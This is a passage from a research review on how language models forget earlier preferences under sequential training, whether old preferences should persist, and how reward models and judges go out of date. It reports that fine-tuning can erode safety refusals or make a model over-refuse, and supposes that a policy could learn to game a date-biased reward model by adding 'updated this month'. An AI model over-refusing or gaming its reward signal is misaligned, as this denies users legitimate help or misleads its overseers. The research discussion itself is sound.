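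The paper also compares the adapter's weights after the first stage with their change during the second, and again finds an angle of about 90°, but this adds very little evidence. Half of an adapter's matrices usually start from random values. For this model and adapter size, the standard starting values have a total length of about 48.9, and the trained adapters had lengths of 48.8 to 49.4. The comparison was therefore mostly between the second stage's update and random numbers, which are at nearly right angles to almost any update.

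### Whether reinforcement learning forgets less

DPO trains on fixed answers from another source, while reinforcement learning trains on answers the policy just produced. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that this difference determines how much a model forgets. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on a new task in mathematics, chemistry or software tool use, with either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm related to PPO. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They repeated this with dozens of settings and compared each method's best results at equal performance on the new task.

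On six tests of unrelated abilities, such as general knowledge and coding, the models trained with reinforcement learning scored about the same as before. Supervised fine-tuning lowered those scores, most sharply when the new task was mathematics, where even a small gain came with a large loss elsewhere.

The proposed reason is that reinforcement learning finds the solution closest to the old policy. Suppose a question has two correct answers, X and Y, and the old policy gives X a probability of 0.3, Y 0.1 and wrong answers 0.6. Reinforcement learning samples the policy's own answers and reinforces the correct ones, keeping the ratio between X and Y about the same, so it ends near 0.75 for X and 0.25 for Y. The KL divergence of this new policy from the old one is ln 2.5 = 0.92. If the supervised data always gives Y as the answer, training pushes the probability of Y towards 1 and the divergence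 towards ln 10 = 2.30, although the resulting policy is no more accurate.

To test this, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, a task where many different outputs count as correct. A curve fitted to KL divergence on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 58% for changes in the weights scaled by Fisher information, the quantity that EWC penalises. For the language models, KL divergence explained 71%. They also built supervised labels that gave perfect accuracy with the smallest possible divergence, and training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

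In one comparison, models trained with SimPO, which learns from fixed pairs of preferred and rejected answers, forgot about as much as models trained with supervised fine-tuning. Models trained by reinforcement learning on only their own correct answers forgot as little as those trained with GRPO. Training on the model's own answers therefore reduced forgetting, while training on rejected answers did not. This suggests that DPO on stored comparisons would cause more forgetting than RLHF on the same comparisons, but the SimPO result may not apply to DPO, which uses a reference model that SimPO lacks.

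Truong, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *φ-DPO*, claim that the reference model does protect against forgetting. Their subject is models that handle both images and text, with the previous stage's model as the reference. They derive a lower bound on the KL divergence between the two models:

KL ≥ (log 2 − DPO loss)² / C

where C is a constant. They take this to mean that a small loss keeps the new model close to the old one. The bound implies the reverse. At the start of a stage the two models are identical, the loss is log 2 and the bound is zero. As training lowers the loss, the bound rises, so the model must have moved at least that far. The reference does restrain DPO, by an amount that depends on β, but Bhandari and colleagues also used the previous stage's model as the reference and still lost two thirds of the helpfulness gain.

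### Five newer tasks in sequence

*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* disputes the evidence that reinforcement learning forgets little. It notes that one influential comparison used datasets released two to seven years before the model, so similar material may have been in the model's pre-training data, and that another study relied on a single jigsaw task.

Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters were trained on five tasks in sequence. The tasks were built from datasets released between May and October 2025 and cover medical images, navigation, geometry, puzzles and financial charts. These results are for the 4-billion-parameter model. The last column, calculated from the other two, is backward transfer over the four earlier tasks.

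| Method | Average accuracy just after learning each task | Average accuracy at the end | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% | −28.1 |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | −13.6 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% | −8.2 |
| GSPO, a later relative of GRPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | −17.7 |
| The researchers' method | 69.7% | 67.3% | −3.0 |

Reinforcement learning with GRPO caused clear forgetting in this test. The model's final accuracy on the navigation task was 15.3%, lower than the 20.8% it scored before any training. Its average on a set of general image and text benchmarks also fell, from 59.5 to 53.1. But supervised fine-tuning caused about twice as much loss on the earlier tasks, and its general average dropped to 44.9. The results support Shenfeld and colleagues' ranking of the two methods but contradict their finding that reinforcement learning leaves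 earlier abilities nearly intact.

The explanation based on old benchmarks is plausible but unproven. The new tasks' correct answers were less predictable to the untrained model than those in the older benchmark, but the new tasks also differ more from one another, and either difference could increase forgetting.

The two groups also disagree about KL divergence. Shenfeld and colleagues measure it on the new task because a developer can do that without old data. The other researchers prove that the drop in old-task reward is limited by the divergence on old prompts, and argue that divergence on new prompts is a reliable guide only when the two sets of prompts are similar. In their tests, GRPO's usual KL penalty, which uses new prompts, helped the middle of three model sizes but made no consistent difference to final accuracy across them. Their method penalises further changes to the weights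 that moved most during earlier tasks. It raised the middle model's final accuracy by 11.4 points over GSPO, compared with 0.2 points when they chose the weights at random. Protecting the weights was worthwhile on these tasks, where the loss without protection was large.

### Forgetting in released models

Developers of released models usually train on broad mixtures, so laboratory sequences of narrow tasks may exaggerate forgetting. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, compared nearly 30 pairs of models from before and after a stage of training, including versions of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. They measured negative flips on 12 public benchmarks as a share of all questions.

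Multiple-choice questions produce flips by luck alone. Two models that guess at random on questions with two options will show a flip rate of 25%, though neither has anything to forget. The researchers therefore subtract the expected number of lucky flips:

chance flips = (1 − old accuracy)/(k − 1) × (1 − new accuracy)

where k is the number of options. With four options and accuracies of 80% before and 70% after, chance accounts for 2% of the questions.

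Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, with larger losses on questions about culture and general knowledge. Larger models generally forgot less. Models trained on reasoning behaved so similarly under supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that the researchers grouped them together. However, models trained on a narrow range of code data forgot a lot.

The study calls forgetting "low" when the flip rate is below 10% and "moderate" when it is 10% to 20%, so a model with low forgetting could still lose the correct answer to nearly one question in ten. Some of those losses are failures to follow instructions. One model trained on code answered with a number when the question asked for a letter, and others buried the answer in a program. The study measures knowledge from pre-training, which can survive a change in preferences, so it is weak evidence that earlier preferences survive too.

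### Lost refusals

Developers almost always want further training to preserve a model's earlier preference for refusing dangerous requests. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this preference survives in seven Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 4 to 80 billion parameters. All were released chat models that already refused unsafe requests. The researchers trained them further on legal or medical mixtures, with one pass over 126,000 preference pairs for DPO or 60,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning.

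After DPO, refusals of unsafe requests fell by 1.1% in the Qwen models and 7.1% in the Llama models, relative to the starting model. If a Llama model had refused 90 of 100 unsafe requests, a 7.1% drop would leave about 84. Fluency in other languages fell more, by about 9% on multilingual tests.

DPO changed the models much less than supervised fine-tuning did. Supervised fine-tuning lowered multilingual test results by up to 29.4%. It also made Gemma 54.9% less willing to attempt requests with missing information, so later training can also make a model refuse too much. Applying DPO afterward recovered some of the losses. The two methods used different data, so these figures can't isolate the effect of the method. They suggest that DPO, which uses a reference model, may forget less than SimPO's resemblance to supervised fine-tuning would imply.

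Replacing the legal data with a general mixture of the same size made the loss of refusals worse, so specialised subject matter isn't the cause. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports a similar loss after fine-tuning Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on even narrower data (school maths, film-review sentiment or code), none of it harmful. Attempts to get harmful answers then succeeded more often, and more often still when the training data included some harmful examples. The paper treats this as catastrophic forgetting and applies continual-learning methods to prevent it. Because these updates contain no preference pairs, a developer who protects a model only during preference training could still lose refusals in the next round of supervised fine-tuning.

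### Why the findings disagree

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Harmon and colleagues test facts and reasoning, which models learn from trillions of words in pre-training. Later training often leaves both in place but makes them harder to elicit. Bhandari and colleagues test a preference that the model had just learned from one pass over a few thousand pairs, which makes it easier to disrupt. Mild forgetting on knowledge benchmarks is therefore little evidence of whether last year's comparisons still influence the policy.

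The relationship between successive datasets also matters a great deal. UltraFeedback's two objectives reinforced each other, while helpfulness and harmlessness in HH-RLHF interfered. Zhang and colleagues' two collections of Reddit summaries, judged by the same standards, fall between these cases, with the reward model losing 4.7 points of accuracy. Order made a smaller difference. The HH-RLHF policy trained on harmlessness first scored 1.7 points higher on harmlessness and 2.4 points higher on helpfulness than the one trained on helpfulness first. With 1,000 test pairs per objective and one training run per order, these gaps could be due to chance.

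The evidence on model size conflicts. Harmon and colleagues found that larger models forget less, while Thede and colleagues found no consistent trend up to 80 billion parameters. Pre-training may matter as much as size. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* used pre-training methods that steer the model towards flat regions of the loss, where small changes in the weights do little harm. These methods cut later forgetting by up to 80% in models with 20 to 150 million parameters. In a billion-parameter model, a short phase of such training cut forgetting after training on maths by 31%. This fits the finding that DPO's second stage moves the weights at right angles to the old gradient, since such steps do the most damage where the loss curves sharply. Two models of the same size could therefore forget very different amounts after training on the same new comparisons.

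### The experiment that would settle it

None of these studies compares unprotected preference training with pooled retraining on a long sequence of human comparisons in a large model. Such an experiment would need at least four preference datasets, used in the order they were collected, because two stages can't show whether losses accumulate. One policy would train on them in sequence without protection, a second in sequence with 5% replay, and a third on all the data pooled. Each would be tuned to perform equally well on the newest dataset, so that a policy couldn't appear to forget less only because it had learned the new data poorly.

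The researchers would run each version with both DPO and reinforcement learning, at about 8 billion and at least 70 billion parameters, with at least three random seeds and two training orders. For reinforcement learning, they would also have to test the reward model separately. People would judge the old pairs again before testing, so that a preference that had since reversed would not count as forgetting. People would also compare the policies' written answers, because all of Bhandari and colleagues' results come from probabilities of fixed answers. Nobody knows how large a fall in margin a user would notice.

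The decision would depend on how far the unprotected policy scores below the pooled policy on the old preferences that still hold. If the gap were no larger than the variation between seeds after four stages, developers could update in sequence without protection. If it grew with each stage, they would need protection, and the replay version would show whether a small sample of old data is enough. The smaller half of the experiment is affordable, since Bhandari and colleagues ran all their training on a single GPU with 48 GB of memory. The larger models and the human judgments would account for most of the cost.

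## Which earlier preferences a model should keep

Researchers must decide which earlier preferences still hold before they can count forgetting as harm. They disagree about which ones do, partly because they have different kinds of preferences in mind.

People who want a model to keep its earlier preferences are usually thinking of safety norms. On their view, a model trained to refuse to help with a poisoning should still refuse after later training on comparisons about recipes or contract law. If refusals weaken after such training, the model has forgotten them, because nobody has changed their mind about poisoning. Retention also protects the model from bad data. Labellers can be careless or easily flattered, and a model that dropped a norm whenever a few thousand comparisons went against it would be easy to corrupt.

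Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, use the example of COVID-19 to argue that an AI agent should match the policies and views of each stage of the pandemic "rather than remaining static". Most labellers in 2020 would probably have favoured advice against a large indoor wedding, but most people today would find that advice out of date.

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *ProgressGym* that today's preference data contains moral mistakes that hardly anyone has noticed yet, and that a model consulted by millions of people could entrench them. They want models to allow for changes like the abolition of slavery, in which societies gave up an earlier norm.

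Few people on either side would drop the refusal or keep the wedding advice. It is harder to decide what counts as evidence that a judgment has changed. New comparisons of answers to the old question are direct evidence, but comparisons about something else provide almost no evidence. Both kinds change the same weights, so training doesn't distinguish between them.

Zhang and colleagues' formal objective adds up the rewards from every dataset so far, without distinguishing outdated preferences from those that still hold. If the first dataset came from 2020, a policy would lose reward at every later stage for giving today's answer to a 2020 prompt.

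### What the standard metrics assume

Backward transfer penalises a model that correctly learns a reversed judgment, because Lopez-Paz and Ranzato defined it so that a larger value is always better, and the labels in the old test set never change. If people reverse every judgment about gatherings and the reward model learns the change, its accuracy on the old pairs may fall from 0.9 to 0.2, a backward transfer of −0.7.

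Average accuracy doesn't correct this. Suppose the new test set contains the same pairs as the old one, with the labels reversed. A model then gets each pair right on exactly one of the two tests, so its average accuracy is always 50%.

| Model after the second stage | Old labels | New labels | Average accuracy | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the new judgment | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.7 |
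| Keeps the old judgment | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato advise choosing the model with higher backward and forward transfer when two models have similar average accuracy. Forward transfer measures how well a model does on a dataset before training on it, so it is the same for both models here. Following this advice therefore means choosing the model with higher backward transfer, which gives the outdated answer nine times out of ten.

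They designed these metrics for image recognition, where the correct label for a photograph doesn't change over time. Their framework also allows one input to have different correct answers in different tasks, as long as the model receives a descriptor identifying the task. A developer could use the date as the descriptor. The old test would then measure how well the model predicts what people preferred in 2020, and a model that could no longer do so would have lost real knowledge. But the preference pairs in the CPPO, COPR and LifeAlign tests are not dated.

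*Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) still follows the convention of measuring forgetting against the best earlier score. On text-writing tasks, that score is the overlap with a fixed reference answer, so a model that changes its answer for good reason can appear to have forgotten the old one.

*Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) instead defines forgetting as a loss of information from the learner's earlier state, because a learner can hold outdated beliefs and still score well, or lose knowledge before any score falls. Changes caused by new information don't count. By this definition, a model that now favours B because people told it to has forgotten only if it has also lost what it knew about the earlier preference. Developers would still need a practical way to test for this in a reward model.

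### Nine centuries of preferences

ProgressGym is a set of data, models and tests for methods meant to follow or anticipate moral change. Qiu and colleagues collected 38 GB of text dated from 1221 to 2022, including books, newspapers, speeches and legal documents. For each of the nine centuries, they further trained an 8-billion-parameter and a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on that century's text. They taught all 18 models to follow instructions using conversations chosen to be neutral about values and not tied to any period.

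The historical models stand in for the people of their time. To compare values, the researchers ask each model 5,104 questions about moral choices and worldviews and summarise its answers as 19 numbers. They measure the similarity of two models as the cosine between their lists, which is at most 1.

The benchmark has three tasks, and each step in a task moves forward one century:

- **PG-Follow** gives the AI model preference data from each century in turn and adds up its similarity to that century's stand-in. The score can't exceed 9.
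- **PG-Predict** uses the same data but gives more credit for resembling later centuries.
- **PG-Coevolve** also trains the human stand-in on the AI model's answers, and then scores how far the stand-in's values have moved towards those of later centuries.

PG-Predict gives extra credit because its score for each century is the model's highest similarity to that century or any later one. If there were only three centuries, a model with a similarity of 0.9 to the last and 0.5 to the others would score 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.7. A model with 0.9 for the first and 0.5 for the others would score 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.9.

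Qiu and colleagues describe their approach as strictly value-neutral, with no assumption about the direction of moral progress. It is neutral about the content of values, but its scoring treats later values as better. Backward transfer assumes the opposite, and both assumptions have many historical counterexamples.

They tested two kinds of baseline. The lifelong method applies ordinary RLHF or DPO to each century's preferences, either continuing from the previous century's model or restarting from the original one. The extrapolative method first projects the preference labels forward. If people preferred A in the last century (+1) and prefer B in this one (−1), the label has changed by −2, so the projected label two centuries ahead is −5. A pair whose label hasn't changed keeps it. Penalties such as EWC resist reversals, whereas this method amplifies them. These are the results with labels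 projected two centuries ahead:

| Method | PG-Follow, RLHF | PG-Follow, DPO | PG-Predict, RLHF | PG-Predict, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong, continuing | 3.58 | 7.03 | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| Lifelong, restarting | 4.28 | 6.91 | 16.8 | 31.3 |
| Extrapolative, continuing | 2.55 | 6.68 | 18.1 | 30.1 |
| Extrapolative, restarting | 6.75 | 6.62 | 29.5 | 29.8 |

With DPO, following each century did slightly better than extrapolating, even at prediction. With RLHF, extrapolating did best when training restarted each time. On PG-Coevolve, extrapolation with DPO scored 39.0 and the lifelong method with RLHF scored 38.6, but extrapolation with RLHF left the model unable to follow instructions.

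Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory, and the RLHF scores look especially noisy. They also tested a simpler, first-order extrapolation. Its printed formula repeats the latest labels, so it should be identical to the lifelong method. But when training restarted with RLHF, it scored 6.24 on PG-Follow and the lifelong method scored 4.28. Either the code differs from the formula or RLHF scores can vary by about 2 points between runs.

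The stand-ins also reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent, as the researchers acknowledge. Every one began as Llama 3, which had already learned from modern text, so the 13th-century model is a modern model further trained on some medieval text. The data is almost entirely English, and legal documents make up about 69% of it by length. If the nine stand-ins have similar values, a model can follow all of them without having to choose between them, which may be why continuing and restarting made so little difference with DPO.

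### Preferences that the model has shaped

Following current opinion is a good policy only if people form that opinion at least partly on their own. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when users instead learn from a model that has learned from them, and each side treats the other's view as independent evidence.

Researchers modeled mathematically how one AI system and a group of users estimate an unknown quantity. The users trust the system to a degree λ₂, and the system trusts each user to a degree λ₁. If the number of users times λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, everyone converges on the truth. Above 1, they become confident in a false value. With 100 users, 10% trust in each direction puts the product at 1. The researchers concede that people may trust a source less as the group behind it grows, so the product need not exceed 1 for a system with millions of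 users.

They also simulated 100 people with GPT-4.1 Nano, using opinions from a Reddit debating forum. Each simulated person repeatedly consulted an "authority" that only summarised the group's own opinions. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the range of views.

Their evidence from real users is weaker. They studied about 838,000 conversations on a public site that offered access to GPT models. After each of three version changes, they found a downturn in the diversity of concepts related to morality, politics or religion in users' messages. Among the most active users, they found a negative effect on all six measures of diversity, but only two of the effects were statistically significant. Over the whole year, diversity on those subjects rose among GPT-3.5 users. The researchers call the evidence preliminary and aren't certain why the drops occurred.

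If a model's answers shape the preferences later used to train it, that complicates the case for revising earlier preferences. New comparisons may partly repeat what the previous model told people, and a developer who reads them as a change in public judgment would be training the model on preferences it helped create. Comparisons collected before most people used chatbots don't have this problem, which is a reason to keep some of them even when they look dated.

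### Forgetting only what has changed

A user who once wanted concise answers and now wants detailed ones probably still wants accurate ones. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) presents a method for cases like this, where some preferences reverse and others stay valid. The method uses a small network to predict how a user will rate each of several answers, shows the user one of them, and receives a rating for that answer only. It also tracks how much evidence it has about each kind of answer, and is more likely to try the kinds it has less evidence about.

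Ordinarily, evidence about a user's taste only accumulates, so a network that has become confident in its estimate keeps using it after the taste changes. PEARL counters this by raising the network's uncertainty when a prediction error is larger than the user's recent average. The increase is proportional to the squared error and applies only to answers with features similar to those of the one it mispredicted.

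The researchers tested this on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated answers from 21 language models. After initial training, they inverted the ratings of some users, so that each one's favourite answers became the worst. These are the average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1, when half the users had reversed:

| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 0.542 |
| Never updating after the reversal | 0.541 |
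| Using only the latest 1,000 interactions | 0.560 |
| Updating, and always showing the answer with the highest prediction | 0.601 |
| Resetting all confidence when errors rise | 0.621 |
| PEARL without selective forgetting | 0.616 |
| PEARL | 0.641 |

Selective forgetting added 0.025, and PEARL scored 0.02 to 0.10 higher than the methods that forget uniformly. When no preferences changed, PEARL did about as well as always showing the highest-rated prediction (0.681 against 0.684).

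However, the experiment doesn't quite test partial change. Only some users' ratings were inverted, but all of those users' ratings were, including any that reflected a taste for accuracy. The figures were also measured after ten passes over the same interactions. After one pass, which is closer to real use, PEARL beat the policy of always showing the highest prediction by 0.004, which was not statistically significant. When the researchers gradually reversed the ratings of 75% of users, selective forgetting added only 0.002.

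Training a language model's reward model is also very different from training PEARL. PEARL's network has about 100,000 parameters and chooses among existing answers, while the language models that wrote them stay frozen. It knows who each user is and gets a rating for every answer it shows. A reward model that scores answers for everyone gets no such feedback on questions that labellers have stopped comparing. PEARL's forgetting also reduces only its confidence. Ordinary training on recent ratings then changes the network's weights without selecting what to keep.

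A method driven by ratings also can't distinguish a norm that people have abandoned from one that a user wants to get around. If users started giving low ratings to refusals to help with fraud, the resulting errors would trigger forgetting, just as a new preference for longer answers would.

### Writing down what must survive

Developers can protect a norm from bad ratings by writing it down. OpenAI's Model Spec separates rules that no user can override from defaults that users can change. Anthropic's constitution for Claude sets a few hard constraints and leaves most other conduct to the model's judgment.

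A developer could use such a document to decide what each update may change. For every fixed rule, they would write test prompts and set a pass mark that doesn't depend on the previous model's score. Other preferences could change to match the new comparisons. The fall from 0.9 to 0.2 on gatherings would be acceptable because no fixed rule covers them. A fall from 0.99 to 0.95 in refusals to help with poisonings would block the release.

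Written rules also help when the old comparisons are gone. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a language model compares answers using written principles to produce new preference pairs. A developer can therefore generate training data for a rule instead of storing old conversations, and can retire a rule by deleting it and regenerating the data. But the model still has to interpret the wording, so upgrading the model can change how a rule is applied even when the text stays the same.

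The main objection is that this lets whoever writes the document make the choice. A few employees would decide what thousands of labellers and millions of users can't change, and the employees' own blind spots would be the hardest to correct. In 1800, respected lawyers drafting such a document in good faith might well have listed slave owners' property rights among the fixed rules.

Defenders of a published document can reply that developers choose which preferences to keep even without one. The annotation guidelines that Nie and colleagues credit for the consistency of their batches are also written norms. A published document at least lets outsiders see and criticise the choice, although it doesn't give them a vote.

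The objection gets stronger as more rules are fixed. Hardly anyone would contest a rule against helping to make nerve agents, whoever wrote it, but a fixed rule on how to discuss abortion or immigration would settle a disagreement in its authors' favour. On such subjects there is a much better case for letting new comparisons from a broad group of people change the model.

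## Whether reward models trained on old data misjudge present-day questions

A reward model can rank today's answers wrongly even if its developer decides that last year's preferences still hold and leaves the model unchanged. This is because the model can go out of date in three ways that need different remedies.

### Facts, judgments and answers

Preference labels can become outdated when facts change. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of asking who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026. Llama 2 answered Thomas Tuchel, but the coach is Luis Enrique. If labellers had compared these two answers while Tuchel had the job, they would have chosen the one that named him, and a reward model trained on their choice would still favour it today.

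People's judgment can change while the facts stay the same. Suppose someone wants an email telling their team that they will work from home on Fridays. Answer A apologises, gives reasons and promises to be reachable at all times. Answer B states the arrangement in two lines. Labellers in 2019 might well have chosen A as the more tactful email, and labellers today might find it grovelling.

The answers can also change, because newer models write them. Suppose two recent models correctly explain why bread goes stale, one in three sentences and the other in 500 words with headings and a summary. Most people would pick the short one. A reward model trained on comparisons from 2022, when the longer answer often came from the better model, may pick the long one. This can happen even if people's preferences have stayed the same, because the reward model's training data included few comparisons between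 two good answers.

### Direct tests are scarce

Few published studies seem to train reward models on comparisons from different dates and then test them on the same present-day questions. The nearest result from a deployed system comes from Meta's social chatbots. Their reward models did only modestly better than guessing on later batches, probably because the topics and answers were new rather than because people's judgments had changed. The image reward model HPSv3 had a similar problem with pictures from newer generators.

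*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) tests whether people's judgments shift over time or are merely inconsistent. The study collected judgments from the same participants in several sessions, trained a small preference model on each participant's choices from one session, and tested it on the later ones. The model's error should grow across later sessions if a participant's views are shifting, and stay about the same if the participant is merely inconsistent. The error grew for some participants. Because these were small models of individuals, the result shows that the effect exists but gives little indication of its size in a reward model trained on thousands of labellers.

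*Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) tests a version of DPO designed for changing preferences, using simulated changes. In one experiment, one reward model labelled the pairs before a chosen point in a sequence of 100 time steps, and a different reward model labelled the rest. The new method's lead over ordinary methods was larger when the change came later. With a change at step 81, four fifths of the pairs had outdated labels, which is the same problem that pooled retraining has when most of its data is outdated. The experiment doesn't measure how often real labellers change their minds.

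Reward models also score about 20 points lower on *RewardBench 2* (2025) than on the original RewardBench. The newer benchmark was designed to be harder, though, so the age of the models' training data may explain little of the drop.

The remaining evidence is indirect. It comes from language models that answer questions, rank search results or act as judges, and from reward models tested on data of the same age as their training data.

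### What the underlying model knows

A reward model inherits the knowledge of the language model it is built on, so what it knows depends on both when its pre-training data ends and when its preference pairs were collected. Training a model from 2023 on comparisons from 2026 teaches it the facts that decide those comparisons but little else about the intervening years.

The date a model's training data ends is hard to establish. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) tested models on 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, scored the answers from 0 to 2, and looked for dates when the scores dropped. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the average fell from 0.72 to 0.19 in September 2023. OpenAI gives July 2024 as the end of its training data, and the model's own stated cutoff is September 2021. Claude Sonnet 4's scores dropped twice, in February 2023 and December 2024,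 which may reflect separate phases of training.

Models often give no sign that their knowledge has run out. After its drop, GPT-OSS-120B declined to answer only 32% of the questions. Pęzik and colleagues also asked Llama 3.1 70B, indirectly, whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. It relied on older, less protective American thresholds and expressed no doubt. By the benchmark's estimate, the model's knowledge ended in October 2023, before new EU rules from February 2024 made 15 the limit. The example is slightly muddled, because a stricter European rule doesn't make the American one wrong in America. But a reward model built on Llama 3.1 could easily prefer an answer that applies the old thresholds to a European worker.

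*Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) provides a cleaner case by testing models on statutes amended after their training data ended. ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome about 40% of the time, which is worse than guessing between "lawful" and "unlawful", and its legal reasoning was never correct. The models seldom declined to answer.

How much this matters to a reward model depends on how many of its prompts have answers that change. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) sorts 4,031 questions into twelve classes by how soon the answer is likely to change, from within an hour to never. It also marks whether that rate is steady. A company's chief executive changes every few years, which is a steady rate, but the leader of the Olympic medal table changes hourly during the Games and not at all between them. About 28% of the questions have an unsteady rate.

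A developer could use these classes to pick out the preference pairs that need checking, though not automatically. Llama 3.3 70B produced the rate labels, which matched human judgment on 76% of a sample of 240. Without examples, six other models chose the exact class for only 29% to 40% of the questions. The dataset also can't be used to estimate what share of ordinary prompts is time-sensitive, because much of it comes from collections built around changing answers.

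### Judges that favour recent dates

In an early study of this subject, *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) called over-reliance on historical data "nostalgia bias" and overemphasis on novelty "neophilia bias". They found that models generally leaned towards older knowledge and became worse at predicting events after their release.

Later work has found the opposite lean when a date is visible. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, gave language models a search query and two passages that human assessors had rated equally relevant, and asked which was more relevant. They then repeated the question with a publication date of 1 January 1980 on the passage the model had chosen and 1 January 2025 on the other. These are the shares of choices that reversed:

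| Model | Reversed choices |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 25.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 21.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8.9% |

Some reversals may not be due to recency. The chosen passage always got the old date, so a model that reversed its preference after any small edit would also appear to favour new passages. A run with the dates swapped would separate the two explanations, but the researchers don't report one.

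Their second experiment has the same weakness. They ranked 100 passages, dated them from oldest at the top to newest at the bottom, and ranked them again. The average date of the top ten became as much as 4.8 years later. But the top ten started with the ten oldest dates, so replacing any of them would have made the average later. Whichever explanation is right, a judge that changes up to a quarter of its close decisions because of one added line is a poor source of preference labels. If a reward model learned to respond to dates in the same way, reinforcement learning could teach the policy to write "updated this month" at the top of its answers.

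Newer judges can compare dates correctly when a question requires it. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested four judges on answers that cited internet technical standards, including 48 standards that newer versions had since replaced. When the question concerned a date before the replacement, the old citation was correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Gemma 4 accepted all 48 of these answers, while Claude Opus 4.5 wrongly objected to three.

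The bias towards newer versions of a law persists in harder cases. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) asked nine models to work out which version of a statute governed a case. All nine scored above 0.70 when the newer version applied and below 0.25 when the older one did, mostly because they applied the newer law to old cases. Together with the results on recent amendments, this suggests that models tend to favour the newest version they know and miss later ones.

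### Cues from retired models

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, give the best evidence on why reward models might misjudge newer answers. They trained reward models on 25 random subsets of a preference dataset, with each pair included in 20 subsets and left out of five. They then compared how well the models ranked each pair when they had trained on it and when they had not. For example, if the models put the preferred answer first 95% of the time after training on a pair and 40% of the time otherwise, they had memorised it.

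In PRISM, one of the two datasets, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which of 21 language models had written each answer. The reward models never saw the names, so they must have picked up on differences in style. They strongly favoured some models' answers, mostly those people also liked. When the model they usually favoured lost a comparison, the reward models tended to predict the result correctly only if they had trained on that pair.

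Similarly, the reward models favoured longer or more complex answers even where these should have lost, and had to memorise the pairs in which a brief answer won. They also ranked compliant answers more reliably than refusals, which is worrying if users start making a new kind of dangerous request.

Such stylistic cues are fairly harmless while the same models are being compared, because the model whose style is favoured usually does write the better answer. They become misleading once new models replace the old ones. Suppose that answers in one old model's style beat answers in another's 80% of the time, and the reward model learned a score gap of ln 4 = 1.39 from style alone. Now suppose two new models write in those styles, and the answer in the losing style deserves a score 0.8 higher for its content. The reward model scores it 0.59 lower than the other answer and gives it a 36% chance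 of winning. A test set held out at random from the old dataset wouldn't reveal this, because it contains answers from the same models. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend testing on answers from models that were left out of training.

The evidence is correlational, and each pair was held out only five times. The main experiments used a reward model with about one billion parameters, although a smaller set of runs with a larger model led to the same conclusions. None of the experiments included newer models' answers, so it is an inference that memorised style leads reward models to misjudge present-day answers.

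More data from the old models might not help. According to *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a reward model depends on the distribution of answers it trained on, even with unlimited data. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time, because different qualities stand out in each comparison. If the old data compares only A with B and B with C, the best-fitting scores put A 1.69 above C and predict that A beats C 84% of the time, when it actually wins 30%. The mistake does no harm until a new policy starts writing both A and C. A model that reads both answers together and predicts the winner avoids this problem, but it still needs enough data about the kinds of answers it compares.

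### What each remedy can fix

The simplest remedy is to put today's date in the judge's prompt. This helps when the model has learned the current fact but favours an older one. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a benchmark on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, describes tests of four base models in which the previous holder of a post outscored the current one in 4.1% to 10.3% of cases, although the models could still recall the current one. Adding a single line with the date corrected 61% to 81% of these errors. The date can't supply facts missing from the training data, such as Luis Enrique's appointment as Paris Saint-Germain coach in 2023, after Llama 2's training data ended. It may also strengthen a bias towards answers that look new.

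Retrieval gives the judge the missing facts as search results or a reference answer, which the judge must then use. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and tested whether judges graded by the reference they were given. On a set of questions that includes fast-changing facts, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 97.1% to 64.3% with random replacements and from 98.0% to 89.6% with plausible ones. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 2.4 and 0.3 points, respectively. The paper presents this as a basic weakness that larger models share, but its GPT-5 figures suggest that the weakness has become much smaller. A new office-holder also resembles the plausible replacements more than the random ones, and judges followed the reference more readily on fast-changing facts.

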